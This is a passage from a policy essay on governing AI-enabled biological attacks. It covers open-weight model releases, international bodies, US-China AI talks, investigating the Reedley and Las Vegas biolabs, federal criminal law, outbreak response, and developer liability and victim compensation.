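Opponents reply that the same independence protects an attacker, who can remove the safeguards and work unwatched. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith (2026) adds that users often cooperate under pseudonyms and without formal oversight. He wants intelligence agencies to watch public forums for signs of dangerous projects. That might catch careless groups, but it would miss a person who downloaded a model and told nobody.

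The disagreement is partly about what a release adds. The first open model with a new ability may change a great deal, but releasing another model like one already public probably changes little. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose agents may increasingly be able to approximate what restricted biological tools do. If so, keeping a design tool private will not delay others from getting its abilities for as long as it used to.

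Even a short delay in publishing a model can be worthwhile, because publication can't be reversed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting six months costs society $500 million in lost benefits, that there is a 1% chance the model is far more dangerous than tests suggest, and that the wait would reveal half of such dangers. Waiting then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $100 billion. For a specialised tool whose delay costs only $5 million, the threshold is $1 billion. This reasoning supports the strictest rules for narrow tools with dangerous abilities and few users, and more tolerance for general models that benefit millions of people.

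Governments could address the biological risks of open models without banning them. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks governments to compare different ways of releasing a model and to consider limiting access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Scientists could still apply to use such a model on a secure server. The endorsers include research centres in the United States, China, Russia and India. Their endorsement doesn't bind their governments, but it suggests that at least some experts in rival countries agree on which models deserve the most caution.

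In the United States, a ban on publishing model weights might also violate the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, but it is unclear whether the same applies to weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. A law that covered only models that had failed a defined biological test would be easier to defend than a general limit on releasing weights. A state could pass such a law for developers within its borders, but the developer might move or a similar model might appear abroad. The national government has the same problem with foreign developers, so neither a state nor the national government can control open-weight models on its own.

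### What international bodies can do

No international body was set up to govern AI-assisted biological misuse. Several have part of the job.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons | Nearly every country, including the United States, China and Russia | None; members are asked to submit yearly declarations | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
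| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Requires national laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private actors | Binds all UN members | A committee reviews countries' reports | The Council could act, but the resolution sets no penalties |
| Australia Group | Agrees common export controls on biological and chemical materials and equipment | 42 countries and the EU, without China or Russia | None | Each member's own export law |
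| World Health Organization (WHO) | Helps countries detect and respond to outbreaks | Most countries, but no longer the United States | Can ask a country about a suspected outbreak but can't force its way in | Mostly advice and public pressure |
| Network of AI institutes | Develops shared methods for testing models | Began with nine countries and the EU, without China | Joint tests by agreement | None |

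The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons regardless of how they are designed, so the ban covers weapons designed with AI. But it is hard to find out who is breaking it, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much of the same equipment, and a government can pass off a weapons plant as a vaccine plant. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

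A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request. The case shows why countries would be reluctant to let any accusation trigger an inspection, since a rival could use one to harass them or learn commercial secrets.

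The Convention's members created a working group in 2022 to look for ways to strengthen it, including verification and a process for scientific advice. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". But in December 2025 INHR was still asking governments to consider creating a process for expert advice, and in 2026 Goldsmith described the Convention as having no provisions for verification. By then, neither the working group nor Trump's proposal had given inspectors any new powers.

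AI could help verification by searching trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for activity that doesn't match a country's declarations. However, only about half the members submit declarations in a typical year, and a model can't tell from satellite images what people are growing inside a building. Its findings would mostly justify further questions. Someone would still have to visit the laboratory, and members have never agreed on who should do that. Members would also have to trust the model, which would be difficult if one country had built it and chosen its data.

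Resolution 1540 legally requires every country to outlaw biological weapons for private actors and to control related materials, which include technology on the country's own control list. A country that listed certain biological design tools could therefore treat controlling them as part of its existing duty under the resolution. But each government chooses which technologies to list, and many lack the staff to enforce the lists they already have.

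The Australia Group could make those lists more alike. Its members already coordinate controls on sensitive equipment, and each decides which exports to license. Like American export law, the group's controls don't apply to information in the public domain, so they could cover a private design tool but not an open-weight one. China isn't a member, so the controls would also miss many developers and suppliers. The WHO can help once an outbreak begins, whatever its cause, but it has no authority over AI companies. It also lost money and expertise when the United States withdrew in January 2026.

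### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss lifting export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The meeting achieved little, although the two presidents agreed later that year that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

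Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI after a two-year freeze, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September they announced what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

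When the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Biological misuse by private groups may be easier to discuss, since it threatens both countries and neither gains from it. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worry about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. Government weapons programmes are much harder to discuss, because each side would have to reveal what it knew about the other.

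An incident channel between governments could start with warnings about individual users. If a Chinese developer found that its model was giving someone in Ohio serious help towards a biological weapon, the Chinese government could warn the US government without handing over the model or the full conversation. The governments would have to agree in advance on what to report, how quickly, and whether the recipient could use the information against the country that sent it. They could test the channel with invented cases.

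China may again ask for access to chips in return for promises on safety. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should refuse such a deal. A good reason to refuse is that the United States couldn't take back chips it had delivered and would struggle to check whether Chinese companies were keeping a promise to test their models. The two countries would need much less trust to share incident warnings and testing methods.

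Scientists have sometimes been ahead of their governments on this. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, including one in London in April 2026. In September 2024, the dialogues produced a joint statement calling for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues list the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan among its Chinese signatories. Such statements aren't binding, but negotiators can borrow their definitions and proposals, and officials can see which ideas experts from the other country already accept.

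### A treaty, a club or one country's rules

A treaty is the only one of these options that could bind nearly every country to the same rule. It could, for instance, require each country to test the most capable open-weight models for biological risk before anyone published them. But negotiators would need years to agree on a threshold for testing, which might be out of date by then. Verification would also be even harder than for laboratories, because a model is a file that a developer can copy in minutes. Countries could count large data centres, but smaller biological models don't need them.

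A club of countries could start sooner. Its members would use the same tests, accept each other's results and require every developer selling in their markets to pass. The network of AI institutes already has some of the technical expertise, but not the legal power. Developers would benefit from taking one set of tests instead of several. Small countries would gain protection that they, like a single American state, have little reason to pay for alone.

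A laboratory could report its results on common tests without revealing its most sensitive questions to other members. Members would have to trust each other's work, so a second institute should check a sample of the results. The club's biggest weakness is that China is outside the current network. Members could first invite Chinese institutes to take part in the less sensitive tests, and recognise their results once both sides had compared methods.

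Unilateral rules are the fastest option, and few developers want to lose access to the EU or US market. But such rules are easy to get wrong, as the June export order showed, because the foreign customers and companies they harm have no vote. Other governments may retaliate or build their own models to avoid depending on American ones. Those models could have weaker safeguards, and the rule would then have shifted the danger to models that the government imposing it can't control.

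The best approach probably differs for each of the three problems. For foreign users of American models, the United States can set rules for its own developers now, and should base them on who the customer is and which abilities they want to use. A club with common tests suits foreign models that companies want to sell in its members' markets. Chinese participation matters most for open-weight models, because attackers anywhere can download a model published in Shanghai as easily as one published in San Francisco. A full treaty is unlikely soon, but the American and Chinese governments could start by agreeing on a short list of biological abilities that developers should test for, and on a waiting period before anyone publishes a model that has them.

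## Investigating an attack, responding to it and compensating victims

Safeguards on models, DNA orders and laboratories will not stop every attack. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks because it thinks no single one would be enough. Three (early warning, tracing the attacker and a rapid response to the outbreak) are mainly useful after a release. RAND expects them to deter attacks too, since an attack is less tempting if it will probably fail and the attacker will probably go to prison.

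Suppose the user in the earlier example releases the agent, and people fall ill in a fourth state and then in Canada. At first nobody knows that the illnesses have the same cause, that somebody is responsible or that an AI model helped.

### The first patients

Local doctors will probably be the first to see the victims, without recognising the attack. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), a review by Congress's auditors of the response to the 2001 anthrax attacks, describes the usual order of events. Patients go to a clinic or hospital, and doctors report anything unusual to the local or state health department. The department compares reports, sends samples to a laboratory and tries to contain the disease. The federal government helps with tests, advice and coordination when a state asks. After a secret release, days can pass before anyone has symptoms.

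Each state decides which diseases its doctors must report, and states share this data with the CDC voluntarily. This works well enough when patients live near each other, because eight unusual cases of pneumonia in one city will attract attention. If those cases are spread across eight cities, they may not seem suspicious until someone compares the reports. For Congress, paying states for the data is legally safer than requiring them to send it, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether its ban on commandeering state officials covers a simple duty to send information.

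In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill in six areas, and five died. GAO found that earlier planning and exercises had helped, and that the agencies generally communicated well. But health officials had trouble reaching the doctors who needed their guidance, and many doctors knew little about anthrax. The CDC supported local officials well but was not fully prepared to run a national response, and it struggled with the amount of information. It later built an emergency operations centre and created a permanent post for a liaison to the FBI.

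State and local officials told GAO that they could hardly have kept up their response if the anthrax letter attacks had been more extensive. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the number of patients depended on where the letters went. A contagious agent would put much more strain on the same laboratories and staff.

Sherwood Randall wants a national monitoring system that doesn't depend on a doctor becoming suspicious. It would test wastewater and use genetic sequencing that can detect organisms nobody was looking for, because a test for known diseases could miss an AI-designed pathogen. Congress would set requirements for coverage, speed and data formats. Wastewater testing would help less with an attack like the 2001 anthrax attack, when only a few people were infected and the disease didn't spread.

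The plan also includes a trust fund for early warning, with matching grants for states and emergency money that is released automatically. Matching grants make sense because much of the benefit of an early warning goes to neighbouring states and countries. In the example, the fourth state's monitoring might protect Canadians, who pay nothing towards it.

### What local officials found in Reedley and Las Vegas

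Local officials sometimes discover a possible danger before any outbreak, but they need a federal agency to respond. After the FBI closed its inquiry into the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, local officials turned to the CDC. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the officials said CDC staff refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. The CDC came to Reedley only after the city's congressman intervened.

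Local officials offered to pay for the tests that the CDC declined to run. In an email, CDC staff said they saw no urgent need because most of what they could identify was neither a listed agent nor a serious threat to public health. But they couldn't identify everything, since many vials had coded labels or none. Local officials say a CDC official later told them it would be illegal to test a sample that wasn't labelled as a listed agent. Reedley's city manager asked what would happen if a terrorist took the label off. The committee thinks the CDC official was wrong about the law.

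In July 2023, while clearing the building under a court order, local officials and contractors reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola". They emailed the CDC that afternoon, but had already destroyed the contents by the time it replied the next morning. The committee found no sign that the CDC had put them in touch with the federal biodefence laboratory in Maryland, which might have been able to help.

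The committee relied heavily on local officials for this account, but the emails support important parts of it. The dispute over the CDC's legal power to test the samples mattered less than it seems, because even without that power the CDC could have asked another laboratory to test them before anyone destroyed them.

The same problem recurred between states. In early 2026 investigators found a suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house owned by Jia Bei Zhu, who had run the Reedley site. Slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management show that the FBI alerted the state's counter-terrorism centre in January 2026, and that somebody had brought items to the house from California. "Back then, we knew there were ties to Las Vegas," Reedley's city manager said, according to ABC30's *Illegal Reedley biolab connected to lab found at Las Vegas home*. The Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas*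 (2026) reports that she also said anyone could have made the connection by searching records on Google.

This time investigators sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal laboratory. But *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) reports that many had degraded so much that the FBI couldn't definitively identify them. A search two years earlier might have produced clearer answers.

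In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud over faulty Covid-19 tests and of lying to the FDA about his identity. None of the charges listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) concerned pathogens. In October the court postponed his sentencing again, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). His lawyer has said he believes Zhu had nothing to do with the Las Vegas site. Howell raises the possibility of a link to the Chinese government but accepts that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal. Without usable samples, investigators may never learn what was in many of the vials.

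Border officials can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

Congress could fix much of this cheaply by giving local officials a single federal number to call and requiring a named laboratory either to test what they find or to refuse in writing within a few days. Courts should also require samples to be preserved before they let anyone clear a site. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI-related emergency, along with written plans and regular drills. Building inspectors and AI companies' safety teams could call the same number. Howell supports a pending bill, the STOP Health Threats Act, that would train local police to recognise illegal laboratories.

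### Finding out who did it

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. The FBI took seven years to reach a conclusion about the anthrax letters. In 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who had killed himself that July as it prepared to charge him. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said he had acted alone. It had earlier named another scientist as a "person of interest", and paid him a settlement worth almost $6 million.

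No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. In 2011 a committee of independent scientists concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* states that the committee took no position on anyone's guilt and saw no classified material. Its conclusion therefore doesn't clear Ivins, but it does mean that investigators may have to combine laboratory evidence with ordinary detective work to identify an attacker.

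The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists two other outbreaks whose origins investigators struggled to establish: foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007 and Covid-19. An AI-designed agent could be even harder to trace, because it might not closely resemble anything in a reference collection. Asha George, who directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, told Congress in her *Statement for the Record* (2023) that many agencies might take part in attribution but the country had no plan or organisation for it. The commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) still called for investment in attribution.

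Sherwood Randall recommends turning FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. The service would have a national library of the typical signatures left by laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and software to spot AI-designed agents. The library would be most useful if the attacker worked in one of those laboratories, as the FBI believes Ivins did, and less useful against the user in the example, who worked in private and whose methods would not be in any library.

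But that user left other evidence. The developer has weeks of conversations, and the DNA supplier has an order and perhaps a delivery address. The anthrax investigators had no comparable records. AI could therefore make some attackers easier to catch, provided that companies keep their records long enough and investigators know whom to ask, neither of which is certain. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, that evidence may be gone before the first patient sees a doctor.

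Investigators can get a warrant for the Californian developer's records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company must hand over data it controls even if it stores the data abroad. The foreign server in the example belongs to someone else, so prosecutors would have to ask the host country's government for help, usually under a treaty, which can take months. Many countries have agreed to preserve computer records quickly while a full request is under way, so prosecutors should ask for preservation first.

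Prosecutors would also need medical records and samples from Canada, with proof that nobody had tampered with them. State prosecutors generally have to send requests for foreign evidence through the Justice Department. That is one good reason for the FBI to lead the investigation, even if a state eventually tries the suspect.

### Federal crimes, state crimes and *Bond*

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to develop, make, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to attempt or threaten to do so. This is the main federal offence, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. The law's definition of an agent includes engineered and synthetic ones, so it already covers an AI-designed pathogen. Having an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years. If somebody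 dies, prosecutors can also use a separate law on weapons of mass destruction, which allows the death penalty.

States can prosecute the same attack as murder, assault or poisoning, and many have terrorism laws too. The fourth state could try the user for deaths there even if he had never visited, because he caused harm inside its borders. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that a state and the federal government can both try someone for the same act.

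However, federal law may not cover every small case. In *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court overturned the microbiologist's conviction. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that a literal reading of the chemical weapons statute would make a criminal of a parent who thought about killing the family goldfish with vinegar. He contrasted the case with earlier federal prosecutions, most of which involved terrorist plots or substances that could have seriously harmed many people.

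The biological weapons statute is almost as broad. Its wording would cover an office worker who deliberately put bacteria in a colleague's lunch, because many common bacteria can cause disease. After *Bond*, a court might well leave that case to the state, which can punish it as assault. It shouldn't matter much whether a chatbot suggested the idea.

*Bond* would not protect someone whose attack crossed state and national borders. Failed attacks are harder cases. If police had arrested the user before the release, nobody would have fallen ill, even though the agent could have started an epidemic. Under the reasoning in *Bond*, courts should consider the harm the agent could have caused as well as the number of people it hurt. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected a *Bond* argument from a man convicted of trying to buy a lethal toxin online, although he never obtained it.

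Prosecutors still have to prove what the agent was. In a case like Reedley, they would struggle to win even on the lesser charge if officials had destroyed the vials without testing them.

The developer would probably not face criminal charges under these laws. Criminal liability for helping someone commit a crime generally requires knowing about the crime and intending to help, and a company whose safeguards failed has usually been careless at worst.

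### Containing the outbreak and paying for the response

| Task | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Can confine people inside the state | Can detain people who arrive from abroad or travel between states, for certain diseases |
| Closures and local restrictions | Broad powers, within limits set by courts and state legislatures | Very little power |
| Medicines and vaccines | Deliver them to patients | Approves them and keeps the national stockpile |
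| Money | Limited reserves; most states must balance their budgets | Disaster funds; can borrow on a huge scale |

States have most of the power to control people's movements. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that let cities require smallpox vaccination, and courts still rely on that decision. But many states restricted their health officials' emergency powers after Covid-19, so officials in the fourth state might have less authority in 2027 than in 2020.

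The CDC's quarantine power covers only diseases on a list set by the president. Some entries are broad, such as severe acute respiratory syndromes, so a new pathogen might already fit one. If not, the president can add it by executive order. This makes the list more flexible than the one that limited the CDC in Reedley, but the president would have to act while the disease was spreading.

The federal power is also limited. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a CDC ban on evictions, which the agency had justified as a way to slow Covid-19. The justices thought Congress had meant measures aimed more directly at disease, such as inspection and disinfection. The CDC could therefore stop an infected traveller at an airport but probably couldn't close the country's restaurants.

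The federal stockpile is more useful against a known disease than a new one, for which there may be no drug. Sherwood Randall proposes a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree in advance to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency. Biotechnology companies would similarly promise research capacity, computing power and factories. Major hospitals would have contracts for clinical trials ready to sign. These contracts may be the most valuable part of the plan, because AI can speed up designing a drug much more than testing it on people.

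Canada needs a warning too. Now that the United States has left the World Health Organization, that warning might depend on direct contact between American and Canadian health officials. They should agree before an emergency on how to give it.

An engineered epidemic might not qualify as a "major disaster" under the Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster aid. The act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. President Trump treated Covid-19 as a major disaster in every state, but an engineered epidemic isn't obviously natural. A president could instead declare an "emergency", which covers almost any event but allows less help. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or epidemic" after "explosion" in the definition.

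### Suing the developer

None of this money compensates a family for a death. The victims could sue the attacker, who will almost certainly be unable to pay, so their lawyers will look for a defendant who can.

Under state negligence law, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. A product liability claim would focus on whether the model was defective. Courts have not decided whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide, but the parties later settled.

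The developer would probably argue that the attacker's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the harm. This defence has worked before. After terrorists used fertiliser in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued the manufacturers. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1999, partly because the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would turn their product into a bomb.

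AI developers have a weaker defence than the fertiliser companies. They test their models for biological misuse, build safeguards against it and publish documents about the risk, so they can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. Courts also commonly accept that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. For example, a hotel that leaves its doors unlocked may still be liable when a guest is burgled.

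The victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference. The developer could argue that the user would have succeeded with a search engine, another company's chatbot or an open-weight model. Uplift studies measure average effects, which are weak evidence about one person. The user's conversations with the model would be better evidence, especially if they showed the user getting stuck and the model solving the problem. Weak attribution hurts victims as well as prosecutors, because victims may not know which company to sue without those records.

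Sherwood Randall suggests protecting companies from some liability if they adopt safeguards such as independent audits and thorough testing. This would reward companies for taking precautions, but victims would get nothing from a company that had met every condition. Congress should offer such protection only if victims can be compensated from another source.

### What nuclear law offers

Nuclear power is the obvious comparison because Congress wanted the industry to grow, although one accident could bankrupt any company in it. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether federal control of nuclear safety barred damages under state law. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated in 1974, shortly before she died in a car crash. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million to punish the company.

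The Court had ruled a year earlier, in *Pacific Gas*, that states could not regulate nuclear safety. A $10 million punitive award looks much like regulation, and four justices would have blocked it. The majority accepted that the award created some tension with federal control, but allowed it because Congress had clearly expected injured people to keep their rights under state law. Congress could make the same choice for AI by adding a savings clause for injury claims, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

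Much of the Court's evidence about what Congress expected came from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to deal with the bankruptcy problem. Large reactors must now carry $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress promises only to consider what else to do for the victims. After a serious enough accident, operators must give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

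The pool also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, since all of them pay for an accident at any plant. This could be useful among AI developers, who know more about one another's safeguards than most officials do. However, a pool of six developers is much smaller than one of 95 reactors, and it leaves out the universities that publish biological design tools. Someone planning a biological attack can also choose the cheapest or least protected model, whereas reactor accidents don't usually involve a criminal.

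### A $200 billion outbreak

Suppose the attack costs $200 billion. Deaths, injuries and medical care account for $80 billion, and the other $120 billion is income lost by businesses whose owners and staff never fell ill. Courts usually refuse to award compensation for such purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. In practice, the victims would therefore have $80 billion of legal claims.

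The developer has $15 billion that a court could take. Congress has required it to buy $1 billion of insurance and to join a pool in which each of the other five developers pays $2 billion. (All these figures are invented.) If the victims win in court, the money comes from the following sources:

| Source | Pays | Running total | Share of the $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own assets | $15 billion | $15 billion | 19% |
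| Compulsory insurance | $1 billion | $16 billion | 20% |
| The five other developers | $10 billion | $26 billion | 33% |
| Federal backstop | $54 billion | $80 billion | 100% |

The developer alone would cover less than a fifth of the victims' losses, and it would go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance at this level would barely help. If the court decided that the attacker's crime relieved the developer of liability, and Congress had not made insurers and the pool pay regardless of fault, the first three rows of the table would fall to zero. The federal government would then have to pay all $80 billion or leave victims with nothing.

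A liability cap like the one in nuclear law would shift costs from the developer responsible to the federal government. If each of the six developers owed the pool $2 billion and nothing more, the pool and the insurance would provide $13 billion. The developer responsible would keep $13 billion of its assets, and the federal share would rise to $67 billion. Congress accepted a cap in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors without one. AI companies are already building models without a cap, so there is little reason to give them one.

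Bankruptcy also weakens the developer's reason to prevent an attack. If a safeguard cost $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this outbreak by 0.2 percentage points, it would prevent an average of $160 million a year in deaths, injuries and medical costs, so it would be worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $15 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $30 million a year, plus perhaps $2 million from a lower insurance premium. A company that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

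The government could narrow this gap by charging developers for the backstop according to risk. If the fee fell by the full value of the reduced risk to the government, which is 0.2% of $54 billion, the developer would save another $108 million, for a total of $140 million, and would buy the safeguard. But nobody can estimate these probabilities with any confidence. Officials could start with rough categories, such as a higher fee for a model that had failed a biological test, but the fee couldn't replace direct safety rules.

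The main precedent for paying victims of a deliberate attack is the fund that Congress created eleven days after 11 September 2001. It paid injured people and the families of the dead, including foreigners, without making them prove fault. In return, they gave up most of their rights to sue, and Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance. The fund was quick and fairly generous, but Congress designed it for a few thousand families, and an epidemic could affect many times that number.

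In the example, only the federal government could finance such a fund, since the patients are in the fourth state and the company is in California. It could pay victims first and then recover what it can from the developer under state negligence law. Families wouldn't have to wait years for a verdict, and a careless company would still face the claim. Congress should set the terms in advance, including whether Canadian victims qualify, because after an attack lawmakers would be under intense pressure to act and the companies would have a strong incentive to ask for a cap on their liability.
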